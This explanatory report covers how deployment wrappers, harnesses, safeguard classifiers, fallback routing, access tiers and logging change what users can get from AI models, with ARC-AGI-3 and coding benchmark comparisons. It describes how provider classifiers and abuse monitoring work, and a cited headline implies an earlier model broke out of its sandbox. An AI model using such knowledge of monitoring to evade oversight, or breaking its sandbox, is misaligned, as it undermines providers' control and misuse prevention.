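# How deployment wrappers and provider controls change what an AI model can do in use

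## What stands between a model and its user, and what is effective capability?

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A computer uses them to calculate which text is likely to follow the text it has received. Opening a file, searching the web, recalling last week's conversation and checking who is asking all require other software. Companies that sell access to models add more software to filter the traffic and keep records. The *wrapper* is everything that surrounds the weights in deployment.

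The wrapper partly determines what a person can do with a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations can apply to use Mythos. A researcher using Fable may therefore get a different answer to a question about a virus than one using Mythos, even though the weights are the same. It makes little sense to ask what a model can do without specifying the wrapper, the user and the task.

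### Where the model runs

A *hosted model* runs on servers that the user does not control and receives requests over a network. Up to four parties can be involved in a request. The developer trained the model, and a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), may offer it to its own customers. A business customer builds a product on it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The end user types the question. Someone who uses the developer's own chat app deals only with the developer.

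A *locally run model* has its weights on hardware that the user controls, so the user also controls the whole wrapper and can rebuild or discard any part of it.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. It can be run locally or hosted, although people often treat "open-weight" as a synonym for "local". A hobbyist may run the model on a desktop computer, while a company may run the same weights on its servers and sell access. That company can check accounts and filter requests like any other host, but its customers can take the same weights elsewhere.

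### The path of one request

Suppose a software firm has built an assistant on a hosted model, and one of its security engineers asks the assistant to find a flaw in some code and test a repair. The request meets these layers, roughly in this order:

| Layer | Who can change it | Effect on what the user can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer; reseller and business for their own customers | Removes capability, or restores it for approved users |
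| System prompt | Whoever builds the application | Adds or removes |
| Input classifier | Developer; a business can add its own filter | Removes |
| Harness and tools | Whoever runs the harness: developer, business or end user | Mostly adds |
| Output classifier | Developer; a business can add its own filter | Removes |
| Fallback | Developer limits the choice of substitutes; business or end user switches it on | Restores part of what a classifier removed |
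| Log | Developer sets the default and approves exceptions | Observes |

The account check establishes who is asking and what they may use. An *access tier* is a class of verified users for whom the developer loosens or removes some safeguards. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, approval for the company's trusted-access programme applies only to a specific person or service, organisation, project, model and product, and knowing a model's name does not give access to it. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may also temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests, and activity in its coding tool Codex can affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT.

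A reseller mostly enforces the developer's terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's rules for its most capable models also apply on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Earlier in 2026, for example, AWS made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to customers whose settings did not allow AWS to retain data and share it with Anthropic.

The firm's application then supplies a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the engineer's words. The firm writes it, and the engineer may never see it. A system prompt can add capability by explaining the firm's code, or reduce it by limiting the assistant to billing questions. It can also trigger a filter by accident. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for businesses that build on Claude, warns that instructions to write out the model's internal reasoning in the answer can lead to a refusal,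 even when they are in a system prompt or a tool description and the end user didn't ask for that reasoning.

A *safeguard classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system, then checks the request and can block the main model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision in which staff rewrote the rules separating safeguarded content from allowed content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. The boundary includes a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. A business can make the filtering stricter, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that customers use its moderation service or build their own filters. But a life-sciences business that needs a less restricted service has to apply to OpenAI for special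 access.

If the request passes, the model runs inside a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its context and memory, and controls when it continues or stops. Examples of harness components from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues include command-line access, tools for storing and removing memories, prewritten guidance for particular jobs, calls to other models, and routines that generate several answers and pick one. A *managed harness* is one that the provider runs, wholly or partly, on its own servers and can change there. Otherwise, the business or the end user controls the harness.

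*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. At step *t* the task has a state *s*(*t*), which covers the full context and any lasting memory. The harness turns that state into a context, *c*(*s*(*t*)), and the model produces an action from that context alone. In the engineer's case the action might be a command to run a test. The harness carries out the action, filters the result, writes it into the next state and begins again. So if the harness drops an error message while shortening a long history, the model cannot take the error into account, however good its weights are.

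Because of the loop, one request from the engineer can also become dozens of calls to the model, each of which may trigger the classifiers. Anthropic advises businesses to plan for several refusals within a single turn, for example when an agent delegates work to subagents. A harness can also reduce capability. OpenAI tells firms whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope, and to stop the action when no review is available.

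Classifiers also act on the output. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer before it starts or partway through, and the company tells businesses to discard any partial answer. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails those checks, the user sees none of it.

After a block, Anthropic's API returns a refusal unless the business has set up a *fallback*, which sends the request to another, usually less capable, model. The business can accept the substitute that Anthropic recommends for that type of request, or name up to three from a permitted list. Some types have no recommended substitute, and those requests are still refused. In Anthropic's own apps, users can opt into automatic switching. The substitute for Fable 5.2 is Claude Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives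 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The API response includes the name of the model that answered, so the firm can tell when a substitution has occurred. After a fallback, Anthropic's service normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, to avoid paying for refusals it can predict. So a single flagged question can lower the quality of help with the harmless questions that follow it.

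The last layer is logging. *Telemetry* means records of how people use a service, such as accounts, timing, tool calls and classifier results, with or without the text itself. *Prompt logging* keeps the text of prompts and outputs for a period so that people or software can review it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both kinds of record, for up to 30 days. Some customers can obtain *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. Logging cannot change an answer the engineer has already received, but the provider may use the logs to suspend an account, and later requests from that account would then fail the account check.

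### Effective and raw capability

*Effective capability* is what a given user can obtain from a model on a given kind of task, through the harness, safeguards and permissions that apply to that user. It is convenient to write it as a success rate:

*E*(*M*, *H*, *S*, *P*, *T*) = the probability that the user completes a task of kind *T* with model *M*, through harness *H*, under safeguards *S* and permissions *P*.

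Safeguards and permissions need separate letters because a safeguard reacts to the content of a request, while a permission settles in advance which models, tools and systems the user can reach. A permission may also decide which safeguards apply. The five terms interact, so their effects can't simply be added together. For example, a better harness does little for a user if a classifier blocks their requests. A firm approved to use a powerful model likewise gains little if its harness loses track of the job halfway through. Effective capability also varies by task, so the same engineer may have a high one for writing ordinary tests and a much lower one for building a working exploit.

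*Raw capability* is what the weights could do with the best known harness and no safeguards:

*R*(*M*, *T*) = the highest value of *E* over all known harnesses, with safeguards off and full permissions.

Nobody observes this quantity directly. Every test uses some harness, even if it is only a bare prompt and a rule for reading the answer. To find the maximum, a tester would have to try every known harness with every sensible setting and computing budget, and repeat the search for each model and task, since Gundlach and colleagues found that a scaffold that helps one model can hinder another. Testers therefore practise *elicitation*, adjusting prompts, tools, harness and budget to get the best performance they can. Because they stop before trying every combination, the resulting score is a lower bound. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report 45.9%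 for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The lower score understates the model's limit by at least 9.5 percentage points, and the higher score is also only a lower bound.

The bound depends on a sound test. A score can exceed the true rate because of luck in a small sample, tasks that leaked into the training data, or a grader that accepts wrong answers. Gundlach and colleagues add that a harness may be so closely tailored to one benchmark that the gain does not carry over to other work.

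This concern predates today's agents. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed "post-training enhancements" such as tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and light further training, and estimated how much training compute would have to increase to match the improvement from each. For most of the techniques, the estimate was more than fivefold, although they relied on other people's results and had limited confidence in each estimate. Because these enhancements cost little, they suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability that evaluators consider dangerous.

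Release decisions now depend on distinguishing what a model can do from what users can get from it. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The threshold applies to the model's raw capability, and the safeguards limit how much of that capability users can reach. If a test underestimates raw capability, the company may never consider which safeguards it needs.

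### Three gaps between the weights and the user

In an invented example, a model completes 80 of 100 security tasks with the best known harness and no filters. With the firm's simpler harness, it completes 55. The provider's classifier blocks 40 of those 55, and the fallback model completes 10 of the 40, so the engineer ends up with 25 completed tasks.

The drop from 80 to 55 is *under-elicitation*, where the wrapper unintentionally fails to bring out some of the model's capability. The firm can reduce it on its own by improving its harness. The drop from 55 to 25 is *restriction*, where the wrapper is designed to withhold capability. Only the provider can lift it, perhaps by admitting the firm to an access tier.

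With *observation*, the engineer still completes 25 tasks, but the provider has a record of them. This makes misuse riskier for the user, so the effect of observation depends on whether the user expects the provider to check the record and has something to lose if it does.

A tester who confuses these gaps may report a safeguarded model's low score on hacking tasks as a lack of skill, when the score reflects restriction. If fallback is on, part of the score comes from a different model. Developers therefore turn filters off when they want to know what the weights can do. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic did this in a test of Claude Opus 5.5, which rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Turning the safeguards off removes the effect of restriction from the measurement, but not the effect of any under-elicitation.

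Some limits fall outside the three gaps because they are in the model's weights. During the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic held back gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. This lowers raw capability, so an access tier that only loosens the filters cannot restore those skills.

Providers also tend to restrict customers more when they can observe them less. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default because, it argues, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A customer with zero data retention leaves the provider fewer records to review. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks apply additional blocks to individual requests from such customers, on top of the account-level limits that everyone faces. A firm that obtains more privacy may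 therefore find that a few more of its requests fail, even though the weights and harness are the same.

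## How does a harness change what the same model can do?

A model works only from the context its harness supplies. The harness can therefore raise the model's success rate by supplying better information or more powerful actions, and lower it by dropping something the model had already worked out.

### The parts of a harness

Tools can do work that language models do badly. A model is unreliable at long calculations in text, but it can write a short program that does them exactly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a winning competition entry, The Duck, in which a small open model plays puzzle games by writing code. The harness stores the state of the game in Python variables, runs the model's code and returns the result. The model can also request the board as an image or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on one region. This makes much of the puzzle a programming problem,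 and developers train language models heavily on programming.

When code fails, the harness can return the error message and let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.4, three attempts raise the chance from 40% to about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, since a good error message makes the next one more likely to succeed, while a basic misunderstanding can make them all fail. The harness also needs a reliable check for success. The Chinese developer MiniMax used such a loop to produce training tasks for its M2 models. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), an agent wrote a software environment and a test script, then received diagnostic feedback after each failed test until the test passed or the agent ran out of retries.

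Long tasks can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. The simplest remedy is *truncation*, which deletes the oldest messages. The Duck does this, keeping only its system prompt and recent history, so it can play indefinitely. But truncation ignores the importance of what it deletes, so a vital early discovery can be lost. *Compaction* replaces older history with a summary, which can preserve the discovery, although each new summary loses details. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives the example of losing the reason an attempted repair failed.

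*Memory files* hold information outside the context window until the model needs it. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes that persist when one window fills and another begins, and it can search the earlier windows for details missing from the notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a more ambitious system, in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, starts subagents and revises its own prompt during a game. The system can thus improve at the game while the model's weights stay fixed.

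Current models often generate a long passage of reasoning before each action, and providers hide much of it from users. A harness can keep this reasoning for later steps or discard it. If the harness discards it, the model receives a record of what it did but not why, and has to reconstruct its plan. *DeepTool* (2026) found that keeping the reasoning between tool calls improved results on all seven benchmarks tested, with a gain of 3.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.

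The benefit of keeping earlier reasoning varies greatly between models. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, gave eight open models up to 794 tool-using tasks, each with two to eight turns. They either kept or deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and left the record of actions and results intact. Deletion lowered one model's score by 51.3 percentage points and raised another's by 3.9 points. Model size did not explain the difference, because the effects on three 32-billion-parameter models differed by up to 51.5 points. For Qwen3 models on tasks from the same benchmark, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of only about 2–5% from keeping the reasoning.

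Retaining old reasoning sometimes helps little or even lowers performance. In the state-tracking experiments of *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), its benefit was at most 7.6% as large as that of generating fresh reasoning at each step, although it grew in longer episodes. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), retention lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results on three of four conversational tasks and raised them on the fourth. Retention should therefore help most in long tasks whose rules the model has to work out gradually.

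Training probably explains some of the variation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the conversation history, and with a summary once the history grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore runs these models in conditions unlike those of their training. MiniMax tried to make its models less dependent on one set-up by varying the scaffolds in its training data. Anthropic also adjusts the harness of its coding tool, Claude Code, to each new model before release.

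### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then complete increasingly difficult levels. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them solved completely.

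The score measures how efficiently the player uses actions. If a roughly median human finisher needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human keeps only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many would keep 1%. ARC Prize in fact stops a run after five times the human number. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight: in a five-level game, the last counts five times as much as the first. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

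Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model's own system. A harness that lets the model test an idea in code before making a move can therefore improve the score considerably.

The official harness offered no such help. It gave every model the same short system prompt and no tools, and it carried the model's visible reply forward to the next turn. But when OpenAI examined attempts by its model GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history can hold about 42 grids.

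In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company ran the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, with two settings switched on. One setting retained the reasoning between turns, and the other replaced truncation with compaction. Sol also produced about one-sixth as many output tokens, the units of text that a model generates. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

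Because the formula squares efficiency, Sol could have nearly tripled its score by completing the same levels with about 1.7 times fewer actions. But it also reached new levels. In one game, it completed all six levels, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so the contribution of each is unknown. OpenAI also had an interest in explaining its low score and selling its API, which makes ARC Prize's own later tests valuable.

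The proper baseline for 38.3% is the 13.3% from the same public games, not Sol's official score of 7.8%. The official score comes from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. There is no simple conversion between the two sets, and it is unclear which is harder. The foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

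### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private set with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface common to all providers, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the context features that a provider designed for its own model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model generates before it acts.

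| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

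At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, where it cost less than half as much to run. The more familiar comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses maximum effort in the Standard harness but high effort in the Provider Adapter. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

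The score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort in the Standard harness, but varies by only 3.2 points in the Provider Adapter. Effort may still matter with a good harness, but scores this close to 100% leave little room to show it. A harder benchmark might separate the effort levels again. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so chance could explain why high effort beat maximum effort by 1.3 points.

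At the bottom of the Standard column, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Chance is a less convincing explanation for this result. Without private reasoning, Astra may have done more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness kept. At low effort, some of that working may have gone into reasoning that the harness did not keep. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

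Astra's action efficiency was also measured in a particular harness, the Provider Adapter, where at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also ran the model in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. Astra used the sandbox in a maze game with guards and moving patrols, writing separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

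Comparisons can easily mix the effect of a new model with that of a new harness. In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and noted the change of harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. TNW had repeated the mismatched pair in its own launch coverage. The two headline figures differ by 92.1 points. Changing the model on the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 of those points, and then changing both the harness and the effort adds the other 37.2. Changing the harness first and the model second could give a different split, because the effects interact.

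### Is the minimal harness fair?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare models. Every model receives the information it needs to solve a game and has to choose what to write down. The foundation also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions.

ARC Prize has reason to be wary of harnesses designed around a benchmark. In early trials, it hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses can contain much of their designers' own problem-solving, which does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

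Others have since reported very high scores with more general harnesses. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its open-source harness, which provides a command line, text search and file operations. The model's official score is 30.16%. TNW reports that the same model cleared every level with an Nvidia harness. ARC Prize does not verify outside results by default, so these figures are weaker evidence than its own comparison of Astra in two harnesses.

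OpenAI argues that the minimal interface tests a product nobody uses. Its own products retain reasoning and use compaction. Any API developer can use the same two settings, and neither is specific to ARC-AGI-3. The findings of Li and colleagues support part of this argument, because if deleting old reasoning harms some models far more than others, an identical interface can handicap models unequally. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad but did not lose their train of thought after every move.

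The Standard harness is good for comparing models under one fixed constraint, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers can get from Astra. The Provider Adapter is a better guide, although customers whose applications discard the reasoning may get much less. ARC Prize now explains both conditions on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page and labels each result with its harness.

### What a managed harness adds

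A developer can build many parts of a harness without the model provider's help, including tools, memory files and summaries of the visible conversation. But the developer needs that help to retain the model's reasoning between turns if the provider hides it. Li and colleagues compared four providers' rules for handling this reasoning. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and ties it to OpenAI's own service. Anthropic shows a summary and encrypts the full version, while Google's Gemini models use encrypted "thought signatures". DeepSeek returns the reasoning as plain text but advises developers to discard it between turns.

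A developer may be able to send encrypted reasoning back to the company that issued it, but cannot read it, correct it or pass it to another company's model. If an application switches providers halfway through a job, the new model normally starts without the old reasoning. The quality of the work can then fall, even if the new model receives all the visible actions and results.

Part of what Astra can do is available only through OpenAI's service. In the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize could benefit from the retained reasoning but could not see it. An outside developer who wanted the same effect would have to make Astra write its working into visible notes, which the Standard results suggest are a poor substitute. A locally run model's reasoning, by contrast, is ordinary text on the user's machine, and the user can store as much of it as the context window allows.

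The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicted that more of the harness would move behind the API. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step. This began as an outside technique for GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Moving the harness behind the API also makes it harder to test a model on its own. ARC Prize gives models no tools, but acknowledges that a provider could be using tools behind its API, where testers can't see them.

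### When quality falls and the weights stay the same

A provider can improve or damage its service without retraining the model. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such damage. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run its models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to a harness in March and April 2026.

| Cause | Start and first correction | Size, where Anthropic gave one |
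|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for a longer context window | 5 August to 4 September 2025 (30 days) | 0.8% of requests at first; 16% in the worst hour |
| A server misconfiguration put stray characters and syntax errors into answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 (8 days) | No figure |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | 25 August to 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5 (10 days); 12 September for Opus 3 (18 days) | No figure |
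| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 (34 days) | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 (15 days) | No figure |
| A new system prompt limited the length of replies in Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 (4 days) | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The compiler bug shows how quality can fall even when the model's weights are intact. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software selects one. Anthropic's software used a fast approximation to find the most probable tokens. For some model configurations and request batch sizes, the approximation returned completely wrong results, so the most probable token could be dropped before the selection. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

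The routing fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

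Users were complaining by early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

The harness fault of 26 March 2026 resembles the ARC-AGI-3 problem, but it affected a commercial product, Claude Code. Anthropic had changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current work was lost. Users noticed repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped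 the cache from making repeated requests cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. InfoQ (2026) adds that many staff used different builds from the public one, and that the evaluation suite was too narrow to catch the 3% drop from the prompt change. It also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing before researching the problem. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults it describes.

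These changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not Anthropic's API, so developers who called Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 from another harness avoided them. Anthropic did not publish a score for the reasoning bug, and results from ARC-AGI-3 or the experiments of Li and colleagues can't substitute for one because the tasks and models differ.

### One open-weight model on different hosts

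Each company that hosts an open-weight model builds its own serving system. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences between hosts in context windows, safety wrappers and API implementations. Hosts also choose whether to use *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time. Quantized weights are no longer strictly identical to the originals, even though the model keeps the same name.

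*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The slowest responses took up to 2.9 times as long on one host as on another. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems, and some of the gap between the best and worst of 19 measurements will be noise. The results are a reason to test a host before relying on it, but they do not establish a stable ranking.

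Small errors in the wrapper can cause such differences. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes many of them to the wrong decoding parameters, which control how randomly the software selects the next token. It responded by enforcing the correct values in its own API and checking that developers return the model's reasoning properly. Further tests still found widespread differences between outside hosts and the official service.

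A faulty chat template can also make a capable model fail to call a tool. The template converts a conversation and its tool descriptions into the exact text format that the model requires. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool use with Kimi K2 while running the model on vLLM, a widely used serving program. It recommends using versions of the model with corrected templates.

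Users can look for such problems by comparing a host's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and removing deliberate randomness from the outputs. The hosts differed substantially in how closely they matched the trusted copy. But a tester cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether a host has degraded the model, for example through heavy quantization, or made a harmless choice, such as using a different chat template. To find out whether users lose anything, the tester still has to measure performance on the tasks those users care about.

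## How large is the harness effect, and which capability should an evaluation report?

Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's high-effort score on ARC-AGI-3 by 45 points, but that is one model on one benchmark. To find out how much harnesses matter in general, researchers need results for several models in several harnesses, so that they can compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of changing the model.

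Gundlach and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Vats and Golev (in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*) all compared the effect of the harness with that of the model. *How good is your harness?* made the same comparison using a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their estimates of the harness's effect range from barely detectable in success rates to several times larger than the model's.

| Study | Design and sample | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
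|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models on a public leaderboard, usually in one general and one specialist harness per benchmark | Harnesses explain more of the variation than models do | Up to about 100 times at equal accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models in 3 purpose-built harnesses; 100 coding tasks, two runs each | 8.5 to 13 points from the harness; 2.5 to 5 from the model | – |
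| *How good is your harness?* | Statistical analysis of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model | – |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models in 3 open-source harnesses; 50 command-line tasks | 0 to 8 points | Up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task |

### What the studies measured

Gundlach and colleagues took their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. For each benchmark, HAL typically runs a model in a specialist harness, designed for that benchmark, and in a generalist one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, the specialist harness matched the generalist one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold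 saving is worth roughly two years of progress.

To compare harnesses with models, they first fitted a regression that predicts the success rate *y* from cost and benchmark alone:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* · ln(cost) + a constant for each benchmark + error

The left-hand side, called the logit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so cost and benchmark accounted for about half of the variation. The researchers then refitted the regression with a constant for each model, and then with a constant for each scaffold instead. The scaffold constants improved the fit more, but the size of each improvement appears only in a chart.

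The comparison may favour scaffolds. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's constant can fit that benchmark closely, while a model's constant has to be the same on every benchmark. Controlling for cost may also remove part of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more.

Gundlach and colleagues describe the work as a first pass and caution that it covers few scaffolds and measures most effects against a single baseline, the HAL generalist. The same scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance.

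Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled experiment. They gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Their improved harness compressed the history and retried failed tool calls, which the minimal one did not. The full harness also checked the work at each step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. The table gives average success rates over two runs.

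| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range across models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

The variance of each model's scores across the three harnesses averaged 18.48 squared points. The variance across the three models within each harness averaged 2.37, so the harness variance was 7.8 times as large. A different model scored highest in each harness: GPT-5.4 in the minimal one, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the order of the two models reversed in six of them.

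The ratio of 7.8 is high partly because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately chose harnesses that differed. They do not claim that the ratio applies elsewhere. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

Vats and Golev compared three existing harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, using the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. The largest gap in success rates was 8 points, or four of the 50 tasks. For every smaller gap, the 95% confidence interval included zero. Such a small sample could miss a real difference of several points, so the result is only weak evidence that the harness has no effect on success.

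Each harness also had its own pattern of failure with both models. Goose failed mostly because of reasoning errors, while OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at checking its work or to run out of turns. OpenCode got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. A developer watching the agent would notice these differences even where the success rates are equal.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated harness effect depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues started from a deliberately bare harness, which left plenty to improve. Vats and Golev compared three working products that already had the basic parts. A generalist harness can also be a poor baseline for a particular job. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for software engineering, and 34% in the HAL generalist harness. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points.

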